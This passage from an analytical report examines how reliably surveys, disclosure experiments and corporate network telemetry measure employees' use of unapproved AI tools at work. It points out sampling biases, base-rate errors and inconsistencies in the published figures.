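PagerDuty's 66% has a bigger problem. Among those who broke the rules, 48% said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. If so, at least 28% of all office professionals at these companies have faced formal consequences over AI. That is very hard to believe, especially since 87% of respondents also said their leaders trust employees to work out which AI tools suit them. Acquiescence bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever a questionnaire suggests, may explain these answers, and it would raise the 66% as well.

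PagerDuty also isn't careful with its numbers. It writes that 46% of people use AI regularly at work and 63% do so at home, but further down the same page it gives 63% as the figure for work.

The British edition, PagerDuty's *63% of UK Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services* (2026), surveyed 250 people. PagerDuty gives a margin of error of 6.2 points for that sample size, and the margin would be slightly larger if the 63% again covers only AI users, so the survey can't show whether Britain differs from other countries.

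### Who ends up in the sample

TrustedTech's 48% depends heavily on how many bosses it asked. Among decision-makers, 65% used unapproved tools, against 31% of those below them. The average of 65 and 31 is exactly 48, so about half the sample must have been decision-makers. In most workplaces they are a much smaller group. If one employee in five were a decision-maker, the overall figure would be

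0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 31% = 38%

and if it were one in ten, the figure would be 34%. TrustedTech's sample is a sensible way to compare managers with their staff, because it includes plenty of both. It is a poor way to estimate what share of all employees use unapproved tools, and TrustedTech used it for that too.

PagerDuty's sample has the same imbalance, although PagerDuty doesn't mention it. Its report gives several results for senior leaders, for everyone else ("mid-level managers or below") and for the whole sample. For example, 90% of senior leaders at least occasionally use AI in their personal lives, compared with 64% of the others and 79% overall. If s is the share of senior leaders in the sample, then

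90s + 64(1 − s) = 79

which gives s = 0.58. Two other questions in the report give 0.55 and 0.57. So more than half of PagerDuty's "office professionals" seem to be senior leaders, which no office could sustain for long. PagerDuty doesn't split the 66% by seniority, but if its leaders behave like TrustedTech's, a normal mix of staff would produce a lower figure.

The use of unapproved AI tools also varies by occupation. In TrustedTech's survey, 73% of IT and telecoms workers used them, compared with 59% of those in finance (Lagonsin, 2026, *It & telecoms workers most likely to use shadow AI*).

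This makes it surprising that SThree and Microsoft agree. Both published in late 2025 and asked about weekly use in Britain. The main difference is that SThree's 50% covers tech workers, who should be well ahead, while Microsoft's 51% covers employees in general. Perhaps tech workers' employers are more likely to have bought them good tools, leaving less need for unapproved ones, but TrustedTech's 73% is evidence against that. SThree's respondents may also have answered more strictly, because they could tell an approved tool from an unapproved one better than most. Alternatively, Microsoft's weekly figure may be too high for the workforce as a whole, or it may be a share of only the 71%.

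UpGuard recruited the employees it surveyed through Prolific, a website where people take part in online studies for money. Like other online panels, its sample is therefore biased towards people who are comfortable with software. CIO Dive reported that fewer than 20% of UpGuard's workers use only approved AI tools. Added to the 81% who use unapproved ones, that leaves nobody who doesn't use AI at work. Either almost every respondent used AI, which would make the sample very unusual, or the 81% is a share of AI users and UpGuard presented it as a share of employees.

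UpGuard's own pages are also inconsistent on details. On its report page, 88% of security leaders use unapproved tools and 45% of workers get around blocks. The press release for the same report, *68% of Security Leaders Admit to Unauthorized AI Usage* (2025), gives 90% and 41%. CIO Dive dates the surveys to 2024, but UpGuard dates them to the summer of 2025. These differences don't change the main result much, but they suggest that the details weren't checked carefully.

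Two more surveys fall in the middle of the range. ManageEngine, which sells IT management software, found that 60% of 700 respondents had used unapproved tools, according to *ITOps Times*. An executive at Okta, which sells login and identity software, put the share at 52% of workers, *Human Resources Director* reported.

### Checking the figures against surveys with less to sell

Everyone who uses an unapproved AI tool at work is using AI at work, so the share of employees who use any AI there is an upper limit for every figure in the table. Gallup, a polling company that sells neither AI tools nor security software, measures this share for the United States. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that in Gallup's nationally representative survey of 23,068 employed adults from August 2025, 45% used AI at work at least a few times a year, 23% a few times a week or more, and 10% daily.

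Cybernews polled employed American adults in the same month, and 59% said they used unapproved tools. The two results can't both be right for the same population. Gallup's is more reliable because its sample is 23 times as large and is meant to represent the whole workforce. Some of Cybernews's respondents may have counted AI features that Gallup's respondents overlooked, such as the summary at the top of a web search. But it seems more likely that Cybernews's sample included too many people who use AI.

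UpGuard's figure for daily use is even further from Gallup's. In the weeks when 10% of American employees told Gallup that they used any AI daily, 40% of the American and British employees in UpGuard's survey reported using unapproved AI daily. The gap remains even if only Gallup's AI users are counted, since about 22% of them used it daily (10% divided by 45%).

BlackFog's sample is just as unusual, with 86% using AI for work at least weekly. Its respondents all worked at companies with more than 500 staff, half were British, and the survey took place three months after Gallup's. Those differences probably explain only part of the roughly 60-point gap between the two surveys.

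Much of the spread between surveys may therefore come from how many AI users each one reached. A rough correction is to multiply the share of AI users who use unapproved tools by Gallup's 45%. This gives 36% of American employees for UpGuard, if its 81% is treated as a share of AI users, and 30% for PagerDuty. BlackFog's 49% is at most 57% of its AI users, which gives 26% or less. KnowBe4's 37% gives 17%. These estimates are crude, because they mix countries and dates, and because people who use AI constantly are probably also more likely to use unapproved tools. But they are much closer together than the published figures, and they make 1Password's 27% look less like an outlier.

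The National Cybersecurity Alliance and CybSafe (2025) polled more than 6,500 people in seven countries, including Britain and the United States, and found that 65% used AI at all. That sets a looser ceiling on unapproved use at work, and UpGuard's figure of 81% is well above it. The Alliance is a nonprofit, but CybSafe sells a platform for managing risky behaviour by staff.

Surveys with neutral sponsors can also produce high figures. The market research firm IDC (2025) found in April 2025 that 39% of employees in Europe, the Middle East and Africa used free AI tools at work, and that another 17% used tools they paid for privately. If the groups don't overlap, the total is 56%, as high as most of the security companies' figures. IDC published the numbers under the heading "unauthorized AI adoption", but they describe who pays for the tool. An employer can approve a free chatbot, as the US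 Congress has for its staff.

### What employers know

Employers could in principle provide a check on what employees report, but the answer depends on whether one asks security staff or direct managers. In KnowBe4's survey, only 14% of security decision-makers reported AI use without official approval in their organisation, but in Cybernews's survey, most users of unapproved tools said that their direct manager knew and approved. These findings can both be true, because a team leader who sees a colleague using Claude has no particular reason to tell the security department.

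Some of the people who answer surveys on the employer's behalf use unapproved AI themselves. In TrustedTech's survey, 56% of decision-makers were worried about shadow AI in their organisation, and 65% used it. A manager asked whether anyone in the company uses unapproved AI may be thinking of her own use, and may not want to admit it.

Security departments also often lack the means to find out which tools employees use. Fewer than 30% of WatchGuard's respondents believed their organisation keeps an accurate list of the software it uses, and nearly 40% said their company doesn't have a full view of the applications its staff use. These are employees' impressions, and many of them would have no way of knowing whether such a list exists. Most executives in the research for Okta, by contrast, were confident in their own oversight of AI, even though more than half of the businesses had suffered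 an AI-related security incident or near miss in the past year. A survey of employers mostly measures how much unapproved use they have noticed, so a company that starts looking for it will report more even if its employees' behaviour hasn't changed.

### Is unapproved use growing?

It takes at least two surveys, asking the same question of the same kind of people, to show that the use of unapproved AI tools is persisting or growing. Headlines can suggest such a trend from a single survey. Based on Ricoh's 2026 survey, Canadian HR Reporter asked why employees "keep turning" to shadow AI and wrote that many are "still using unsanctioned tools".

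No survey in the table includes an earlier result for the same question. Microsoft had also polled British employees in January 2025 and compared some of the answers, but it gave no January figure for unapproved tools. The share who "didn't know where to start with AI" fell from 44% in January to 36% in October, and the share who felt optimistic, excited or confident about AI rose from 34% to 57%.

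KnowBe4's two surveys don't establish a trend either. In the one published in 2025, 60.2% of employees in six countries used AI at work, and in the 2026 survey 82% did. The second survey covered 13 countries or regions, so some of the 22-point rise may come from the places KnowBe4 added. Neither figure measures the use of unapproved tools.

Comparing headlines can suggest a false trend. TechRadar reported unapproved use at 55% in 2023, from Salesforce's survey, and at 55% again in July 2026, from KnowBe4's. These figures don't show that use held steady for nearly three years, because the first came from a base error, and the second covers only Britain and may not be right. Also, "unapproved" in Britain in 2023 often meant that the employer hadn't yet thought about generative AI. According to *More than Half of Global Generative AI Adopters Use Unapproved Tools*, Salesforce's British announcement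 of the 2023 results, 52% of British workers said their company had no policy on generative AI, against 37% worldwide.

Gallup does repeat its question, though it covers AI use of every kind. Between the second and third quarters of 2025, the share of American employees who used AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 40% to 45%, and the share who used it a few times a week or more rose from 19% to 23%. The link to unapproved use is simple:

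share of employees using unapproved tools = share using AI × share of AI users who use unapproved tools

If the last term stays the same, unapproved use grows at the same rate as AI use. If employers provide good tools quickly enough, the last term falls, and unapproved use can shrink even while more people use AI.

Salesforce and KnowBe4, two and a half years apart, each published the share of employees who use AI and the share of those users who use unapproved tools. Multiplying the two shares gives 28% × 55% = 15% of employees using unapproved tools in 2023 and 82% × 37% = 30% in 2026. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a smaller share of AI users now use unapproved tools, but AI use has grown so much that the share of all employees using them has doubled.

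The fall from 55% to 37% may not be real. Salesforce counted anyone who had used an unapproved tool, while KnowBe4 asked which description best fits a person's daily work, so someone who used such a tool once in the past would count only in the first survey. The doubling is more reliable, because KnowBe4's stricter question should have lowered its result. But that result could still be too high, because KnowBe4 polled only larger organisations, where the share of AI users may be higher, and because not every tool that people find for themselves is unapproved. More employees very likely use unapproved AI now than in 2023, mainly because so many more use AI at all. It is unknown whether the share has risen or fallen since 2025.

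## Experiments on whether people admit to using AI

Some people who use AI at work may not admit it in a survey. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. It isn't obvious which way this bias runs for AI use, because a person who uses a chatbot may look lazy to one colleague and up to date to another. So it helps to know what people lose by admitting they use AI before asking whether they lie about it.

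### What an admission costs

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each one. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to mention the tool.

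They were right to worry, because another 1,215 people who rated fictional employees with help from AI, help from a colleague or no help at all judged the AI users lazier and less competent, whatever the employee's age, gender or job. But when 1,718 people played hiring managers, with pay that depended on how well their chosen candidate performed, the penalty varied with the judge's own AI use. Those who didn't use AI tended to pick candidates who didn't either, and frequent users preferred daily users. In the last experiment the penalty disappeared for digital tasks that suit AI, such as sending personalised emails. Much shadow AI use involves tasks of that kind, so the stigma may be weakest where people use these tools most. Reif's main reservation is that the judges were strangers going on a first impression.

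*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, in which those who disclosed using AI were trusted less than those who said nothing. Trust was 16%, 18% and 20% lower in three of the settings, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. People who viewed technology favourably still penalised disclosure, but less. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it, so keeping quiet helps an employee only if nobody finds out.

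The two researchers followed this up in 2026 with *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, in which 94 people read a letter from a managing director dismissing a warehouse worker. Half of them saw that ChatGPT had drafted it. They trusted the director less than the other half did, by 0.46 standard deviations, a little under half the typical spread of people's answers. A replication gave the same pattern. With so few people, the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. A dismissal letter is also probably one of the worst things to admit having a chatbot write. Here too, participants didn't know the person they were judging.

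Other experiments also found that people judge AI users more harshly. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower for identical code when they believed AI had helped write it. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, a 2026 experiment with 1,030 people, found that participants saw family doctors who advertised that they use AI as less warm and less competent than those who said they never do. The effect was stronger among younger participants, so the stigma may not fade as a new generation arrives.

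For *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* (2026), the software company Atlassian asked 961 American knowledge workers to judge the same email from the same imaginary colleague, with or without a note that AI had helped. With the note, they were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. Atlassian also reports that they rated the colleague "10x lazier", which is hard to interpret because laziness has no natural unit. The laziness penalty almost vanished among people whose teams celebrate AI. Atlassian takes this as proof that changing workplace culture would solve the problem, but it didn't assign anyone to a team, and people on such teams may already like AI more.

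All of these experiments used imaginary colleagues or scenarios. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) came closest to a real workplace by hiring 450 freelancers on the job site Upwork to categorise images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback would decide who got more work at double the pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer. Workers whose switching was visible switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others, and they were less accurate (76.4% against 79.1%).

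People gave up some accuracy, and with it some chance of better-paid work, to look less dependent on a tool their employer had supplied. They did this even though Almog had told them that the evaluator would judge only how accurate they would be in another session. Their fear had some basis. When Almog later had returning workers rate one another, following three more AI recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. But the effect of being watched was modest, at four points, and most workers used the AI much as before. Some people who use a tool less when their employer is watching might prefer one the employer can't see, but Almog didn't test that.

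### Asking about other people

People who have a reason to hide their AI use may still admit it to a pollster, who can't fire them. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, a 2024 survey of 180 chatbot users, 62% told researchers they had used a chatbot secretly.

Indirect questioning methods let people reveal a behaviour without confessing to it. The simplest is to ask people what others do. In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI themselves, compared with 90% for their peers. The paper's abstract names social desirability bias as a key driver of the gap, based partly on the students' own explanations.

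The 30-point gap is at best an upper estimate of the lying, because students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI, as the public broadcaster KQED pointed out. They notice the classmate with ChatGPT open in the library but not the one writing alone, and they keep reading in newspapers that everybody cheats. The students' explanations don't settle this, because someone who wrongly believes that 90% use AI will also have an explanation for why so few admit it.

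### The list experiment

A list experiment asks employees about their own behavior instead of having them guess about other people's. Suppose a pollster randomly splits 1,000 employees into two groups of 500. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home this month" and "I usually eat lunch at my desk". The second group sees the same four plus a fifth, "I have used an AI tool that my employer has not approved". Employees in both groups report only how many statements are true of them, not which ones.

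Say the first group's average count is 2.1 and the second group's is 2.6. Because the split was random, the harmless statements should contribute about 2.1 in both groups. The fifth statement must account for the rest:

2.6 − 2.1 = 0.5

Each person for whom the statement is true adds one to the total, so an average of 0.5 means it is true of 50% of the group. The pollster learns the share without learning who belongs to it. If only 30% admit it when asked directly, the 20-point gap is an estimate of the share who conceal it.

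The method works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they answer the others. It doesn't protect anyone for whom all five statements are true, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive one applies to them. Researchers therefore include one statement that is true of almost nobody. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that such techniques can confuse people, or make them suspicious by signalling that the subject is sensitive.

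It is also imprecise, because the harmless statements add noise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error in the example is

1.96 × √( 1/500 + 1/500 ) = 0.124

or about 12 points either way. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of about 3 points. To match that, the list experiment would need 16 times as many people.

### What list experiments have found about AI

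*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) reports a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates in May 2023. The sensitive statement was that the student had used ChatGPT to cheat in assignments or tests. Students had reason to hide this, because a first offence meant failing the course and a repeat could mean expulsion. The average count was 1.821 without the statement and 2.058 with it, which implies that 23.7% had cheated. Only 9.6% admitted it when asked directly.

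This is the clearest evidence that people conceal forbidden AI use, but it is weaker than the abstract's phrase "almost threefold" suggests. The 14-point gap has a margin of error of nearly 14 points. One of the subgroup results is impossible. Nguyen and Goto estimate about 33% for women in later years of study and put the difference from newly enrolled women at 43 points, which leaves the newly enrolled at minus 10%. Students also didn't conceal their intention to cheat in future, which 22.5% admitted when asked directly, compared with an estimate of 21.6% from the list method. It is odd that students too afraid to admit past cheating would openly say they planned to do it again. Perhaps an intention felt safe to admit because nobody can be punished for it yet.

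Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with paid adult participants in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. On 28 July 2026 they asked 2,500 workers on Prolific, the site where UpGuard found its respondents, whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study there. When asked directly, 11.3% said yes. The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. Each person in the list experiment answered two lists, only one of which contained the sensitive statement. This made the estimate more precise than a single list would have.

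On its own, that result suggests that people who answer online surveys are fairly honest about AI. But Sehgal and colleagues also had 408 weekly ChatGPT users who had donated their chat histories, and they matched these against the workers' Prolific records. Of this group, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. About 63% of the surveyed workers were weekly ChatGPT users too. If they behaved like the donors, then at least

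0.63 × 0.68 = 0.43

or 43% of the surveyed workers had used AI on a study, three times what the list experiment found.

The donors were a selected group, but selection would have to be strong to account for a gap that large. Forgetting may explain it better. The donors averaged about 1,700 submissions each, and only 13.5% of donors had used ChatGPT on at least 2% of theirs. Someone who asked ChatGPT about one question two years ago may have forgotten it, or may not think of it as help. Giving people less reason to lie, as a list experiment does, wouldn't help them remember.

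People seem to misreport their own AI habits even when they have little reason to lie. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 52 people described how they used chatbots and then donated their chat histories, and only 12 correctly named the role in which they used them most. An "ever used" question about unapproved tools may therefore miss many people who used them once or twice, but it would miss far fewer daily users, who matter more to an employer.

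### Errors that raise the figures

Employees who guess at their company's policy may overstate unapproved use by calling an allowed tool unapproved, or understate it by making the opposite mistake. A survey question can also leave out the true answer. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams at a software organisation, included an option for people who know the AI policy and follow it but none for people who know it and don't. Anyone who knowingly broke the policy had to choose an inaccurate answer, which would have hidden the rule-breaking.

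People may also exaggerate their AI use. On the Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the host, Hal Weitzman, suggested that workers might over-report it because most employers now want it, and Imas agreed that the context matters. There is a little evidence for this in a survey by the website Omni Calculator, in which about one in ten workers said they had told someone at work that they used AI for a task they had done themselves. Such false claims would inflate figures for AI use in general, but they are less likely to inflate figures for unapproved tools, since someone who wants to please the boss would presumably claim to use the company's own.

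Careless answers are a more serious problem for small percentages. Someone who clicks at random on a yes-or-no question says yes half the time. If the true figure is 20% and one respondent in ten clicks at random, the survey will report

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23%

The same carelessness would turn a true 80% into 77%, so it pulls every result towards 50%. This also happens in a list experiment. Random answers average 2 when the range is 0 to 4 and 2.5 when it is 0 to 5, and the difference of 0.5 implies 50%.

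Respondents could also produce bad answers by having chatbots fill in the questionnaires, but this seems to be a minor problem on Prolific. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers had used ChatGPT in only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those.

### Does any of this measure unapproved use?

The comparisons suggest that people under-report their AI use. When researchers checked direct answers against indirect ones or chat histories, people admitted to less AI use than the other method showed, or to about the same amount. The shortfall varies too much to be used to correct survey figures, and it probably depends on what the person stands to lose. Admitting to AI use in general may now carry little risk in many offices. In a separate Atlassian survey of 1,006 American knowledge workers, 94% said they use AI at work and nearly 80% said they are open about it with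 managers and peers. Employees who use a tool their company has banned are in a position closer to that of the Vietnamese students.

None of these studies measured how many employees conceal their use of unapproved tools. Ling and colleagues asked about AI use of any kind, Almog's workers used AI that came with the job, and Nguyen and Goto measured forbidden use by students. Sehgal and colleagues asked about AI use with or without permission. They confirmed 61 submissions in which a worker used ChatGPT although the instructions prohibited AI, and researchers paid for all 60 that reached a payment decision. But Sehgal and colleagues usually couldn't see a study's rules, so they couldn't tell how common such violations were. *Academics and Generative AI* (2025) used indirect questions to look for gaps between policy and practice at universities, but all 214 respondents had to be AI users, so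 it can't show how many academics hide their use.

The highest survey figures are probably still too high, despite under-reporting. In a survey such as UpGuard's, polling too many AI users probably raised the result by more than concealment lowered it.

The missing experiment would be easy to design but expensive to run. It would repeat the invented example above with real employees. With the same spread of answers, a margin of error of five points would take about 6,100 people, more than most surveys of unapproved AI use have polled. A sponsor can get a more precise number, and a simpler headline, by asking 1,000 people directly.

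## What network and device records show

To find out whether employees use ChatGPT without asking them, a company can check its telemetry, the automatic records of activity on its networks, browsers and devices. Telemetry doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. But it covers little beyond the company's own equipment and accounts, and most of the firms that publish it sell monitoring or security software.

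### How a company can observe AI use

Suppose an analyst pastes a customer list into ChatGPT on her work laptop. Her employer has four main ways to find out.

The simplest way to detect AI use is to look at web traffic. Many companies route everything their laptops send to the internet through a filter, which logs the site, the time and the device. The filter compares each site with a list of AI services, so a visit to chatgpt.com counts as AI use. New services appear too quickly for anyone to list them all, so Zscaler, which runs such filters for about 9,000 organisations, also uses software that classifies unfamiliar sites by their text and images. In Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026), a third of AI traffic matched no specific application known to Zscaler. A log of sites also doesn't show which account an employee used, because people use both consumer and enterprise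 accounts at chatgpt.com.

To find that out, the company needs to know which email address she signed in with. Software in the browser, or a filter that decrypts the traffic, can record whether it was a personal or a work address. The company's login system also keeps a record when employees connect outside tools to their work accounts. The Next Web's *Shadow AI is already inside your company* describes someone who adds an AI meeting tool and clicks "Allow" when it asks for access to their calendar. But the login system has no record if the analyst signs in to ChatGPT with her personal email. If she opens a free account with her work email, a crude check will count it as a company account.

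The company can also list her browser extensions, which are small add-on programs such as a writing assistant that corrects text as she types. The list shows what she has installed but not whether she uses it.

Finally, data loss prevention (DLP) software can inspect what she types or uploads before it leaves the laptop or the network. It looks for patterns, such as a number formatted like a US Social Security number, and blocks the upload, warns her or logs it when it finds a match. DLP shows what she tried to disclose, but it misses anything its rules don't describe, such as a merger plan written in ordinary prose. It can also flag harmless text. The most common violation in Zscaler's data is "name leakage", and almost every business email contains a name. According to Netskope, another company that filters web traffic, only half of organisations use DLP on AI tools, so the other half record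 no violations even if their staff upload sensitive data.

None of these methods would catch the analyst if she photographed her screen with her own phone and uploaded the picture over the mobile network, or if she typed a prompt on her home computer. Thomson Reuters warns that controls may drive employees' AI use "further underground" unless the employer also offers tools that meet their needs. Recorded AI use would then fall even if employees were using AI as much as before.

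AI features inside approved software are hard to count for a different reason. Traffic to Jira, a project management program, may look much the same whether or not someone clicks the button for an AI summary. Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations* reports that roughly 95% of users work with applications that have built-in AI features, though many may never have used those features. Counting them all would make AI use look almost universal, but leaving them all out would miss some real use.

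### Verizon's 45%

The most quoted records come from the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) by Verizon, an American phone company, which combined data from many organisations for the year to October 2025. It found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices (at least once every 15 days), up from 15% a year earlier. The figure covers AI use "authorized or not", so it includes employees who use only the company's own Copilot.

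Verizon gives a separate figure for accounts. It found that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts, down from 72%.

Several publications mixed these up. The headline of Nasstar's *Shadow AI triples in a year* continues "as 45% of employees use unapproved tools at work", although the article's first sentence describes the 45% correctly. Verdict wrote that the share of employees using shadow AI rose from 15% to 45%. Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026) misreported the 67% of users as 67% of employees. Verizon contributed to the confusion over the 45% by putting it in a paragraph that begins with "unauthorized GenAI services".

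If the 67% is a share of the regular users, the share of all employees who regularly use AI and do so through non-corporate accounts is

0.67 × 45% = 30%

and the year before it was

0.72 × 15% = 11%

Nasstar's claim that shadow AI has tripled may be nearly right, even though its 45% figure is wrong. KnowBe4's survey found that 30% of employees find at least some of their own AI tools. That matches Verizon's 30%, but partly by coincidence, because someone who uses a company-approved chatbot through a consumer account counts toward Verizon's figure but not necessarily KnowBe4's.

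Some of the increase may come from a change in which companies Verizon had data on. Verizon warns that its contributors "come and go", which affects its data. Cybersensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction* attributes both the 45% and the 67% to Keep Aware, a browser-security firm. If that is right, and the earlier 15% came from a different firm's customers, the two years aren't strictly comparable. A rise from 15% to 45% is too large to dismiss for that reason alone, but I would not calculate a growth rate from it.

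Verizon also found that in the average company more than 15% of users had unauthorised AI browser extensions. Many of these collect information about the pages a person visits, including internal ones, so they can disclose company data without anyone typing a prompt.

### Other counts of people

Netskope reports a far lower figure for almost the same period, with 15% of users in its average organisation using AI applications each month. Its figure should be higher than Verizon's, because it should be easier to qualify as a monthly user than as one of Verizon's regular users. It may be lower because 90% of the organisations in Netskope's data block some AI applications. It may also be lower because Netskope reports on the average organisation, so a firm with 200 staff may count as much as one with 50,000. If large firms use AI more, this would make the figure lower than the share of all employees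 who use AI.

ActivTrak, which sells software that tracks employees' computer activity, has a much higher figure. According to AI Productivity's *New Report*, ActivTrak's records of 163,638 employees at 1,111 companies show that 80% use AI tools, though that may include people who tried one once. Telemetry estimates of AI use at work therefore range from 15% to 80%. Like survey results, they depend on who is in the sample and what counts as use.

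Netskope's figures on accounts are more useful, because they follow a change over time. The share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in a year, while the share with accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. The latest figures include the 9% who use both. Over the same year, the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled. The number of people using personal accounts therefore changed by a factor of roughly

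3 × 47 / 78 = 1.8

The share of AI users with personal accounts fell sharply, but the number of people with them rose by about 80%. The Salesforce and KnowBe4 surveys suggested a similar pattern between 2023 and 2026.

Help Net Security reports an even larger shift in Europe, where the share of users on personal accounts fell from 79% to 43% and the share on managed accounts rose from 28% to 72%. The share who switch between the two also rose, from 7% to 15%, so giving people a company account doesn't always end their use of a personal one. Verizon's drop from 72% to 67% is in the same direction but much smaller.

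### People, applications and transactions

Many of the largest numbers in this field don't count people. For example, a company with 1,000 employees might have ten AI tools. Two are approved chatbots, and 500 people each send them 20 requests a day. The other eight are unapproved and have five users each, all different people. Seven of these are chatbots, and each user sends 20 requests a day. The eighth is a writing assistant that checks text constantly and sends 4,000 requests a day for each user.

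| What is counted | Unapproved | Total | Unapproved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Employees | 40 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Requests per day | 20,700 | 30,700 | 67% |

All three percentages describe the same company, and a security firm could put any of them in a headline.

TechRadar's *Almost all AI tools are now running with no oversight from IT* covered a report by Reco, which sells security software for AI agents. The headline's "almost all" meant 80% of the AI tools at 62 large companies between January and August 2026. According to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*, the count included browser extensions and the connectors that link AI agents to other software. An extension with one user counts as much as a chatbot with 10,000, so the figure can't be compared with a share of employees. It is still useful to an IT department, which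 has to check every tool that can read company files.

Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) also gives a figure of 414 unapproved AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-sized firms. This is a rate, so a firm with 50 employees would reach it with about 21 unapproved tools. Netskope found an average of eight AI applications per organisation, and 89 in the top 1%. Its count presumably leaves out many of the extensions and connectors that Reco includes.

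In its earlier 2025 report, Reco counted people and found that 27% of the workforce at smaller companies used unapproved AI tools, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Study Reveals 400+ Days of Hidden AI Tool Usage Across Enterprises*. A count of people is much closer to what the surveys are meant to measure.

Zscaler counts transactions, roughly the individual requests a device sends to a service. It recorded 989.3 billion in 2025, or about 300,000 per organisation per day. Netskope's average organisation sends 18,000 prompts a month, or about 600 a day. The two companies have different customers, but most of this 500-fold gap must come from counting different things, since one prompt can produce many requests and some software sends requests without any prompt.

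Grammarly, a writing assistant, accounted for 327 billion of Zscaler's transactions, nearly three times as many as ChatGPT. It works in the background while people type, so it probably sends requests far more often than a chatbot does, and its higher count doesn't mean that it has three times as many users. Zscaler's total also includes blocked attempts, and its customers blocked 171 billion of the Grammarly transactions, more than half. The report puts overall growth in AI transactions at 91%, but Zscaler (2026) corrected this to 83% in its press release.

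The choice of unit can also change how popular a product looks. Prodoscore (2026), which sells software that measures employees' on-screen activity, compared ChatGPT with Microsoft's Copilot at 72 companies, by number of users and by hours of use. The table also includes figures calculated from Netskope's and Zscaler's data.

| What is counted | Source | ChatGPT compared with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
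| Organisations where anyone uses it | Netskope | 1.5 times as many |
| Employees | Prodoscore | Nearly 3 times as many |
| Hours of use | Prodoscore | Nearly 5 times as many |
| Transactions | Zscaler | 4.7 times as many |

The exact ratios don't mean much because the customers differ from row to row. But the two products look like close rivals only in the count of organisations.

Prodoscore also announced that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, three of the five most-used tools, "operate outside of IT provisioning". It seems to have classified the tools by brand, but an employee who uses ChatGPT Enterprise is using a tool her IT department provides. Without login data, Prodoscore's figures can't show how much of this use was unapproved.

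Akamai, an internet security company, reports that 47% of workplace AI conversations take place through personal identities, based on data from LayerX, a browser-security firm it acquired. Netskope also reports 47%, but its figure is a share of AI users. If people with company accounts chat more often than people with personal ones, personal accounts will make up a smaller share of conversations than of users.

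Policy violations are another measure, and they tend to involve few people. In Netskope's average organisation, 3% of AI users commit a combined 223 violations a month. Since 15% of all users use AI applications, fewer than one user in 200 commits these violations.

### Whose employees are in the records

The companies in these datasets have all bought security or monitoring software, or belong to a group that has. They are probably larger than average and more likely to employ people who work at computers. Finance and insurance produced 23% of Zscaler's AI traffic.

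The contrast with employers at large is striking. Fortune (2026) reports a US Census Bureau survey in which fewer than 19% of American business establishments had adopted AI. Netskope found ChatGPT in use at 77% of its organisations. Much of this gap may come from size, because a large organisation needs only one user to count. If each employee has a 1% chance of using ChatGPT, independently of the others, the chance that a company with 150 employees has at least one user is

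1 − 0.99^150 = 78%

For a company with ten employees, it is only 10%. The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they have adopted AI, and an owner may not count one employee's personal account as adoption.

For individual employees, the best comparison is with Gallup's August 2025 survey, which included people who never use a computer at work. Gallup also found 45%, but it counted use at least a few times a year, while Verizon counted use at least once every 15 days. The employees in Verizon's data were therefore probably heavier users than the workforce in general. Counting only people with company devices leaves out many cleaners, drivers and shop assistants, which would by itself raise the percentage.

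Netskope's monthly figure of 15% is lower than even the 23% in that survey who used AI a few times a week or more. Another Gallup survey found that 15% of employees use AI every day. Netskope's figure is therefore probably too low as a measure of all AI use, perhaps because its customers control AI more tightly and because its count misses AI use on phones and in built-in features. Zscaler's customers blocked 39% of the AI transactions in its data. These datasets can therefore understate AI use because the companies in them have stricter controls than employers with no filter, or overstate it because those companies have more office workers.

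### How the records compare with the surveys

Records and surveys agree most closely about people who already use AI. In the records, between 47% (Netskope) and 67% (Verizon) of AI users have personal or non-corporate accounts. In the surveys, between 37% (KnowBe4) and 66% (PagerDuty) of AI users find their own tools or use forbidden ones. These behaviours differ, but both sources suggest that AI users commonly go outside their employer's arrangements.

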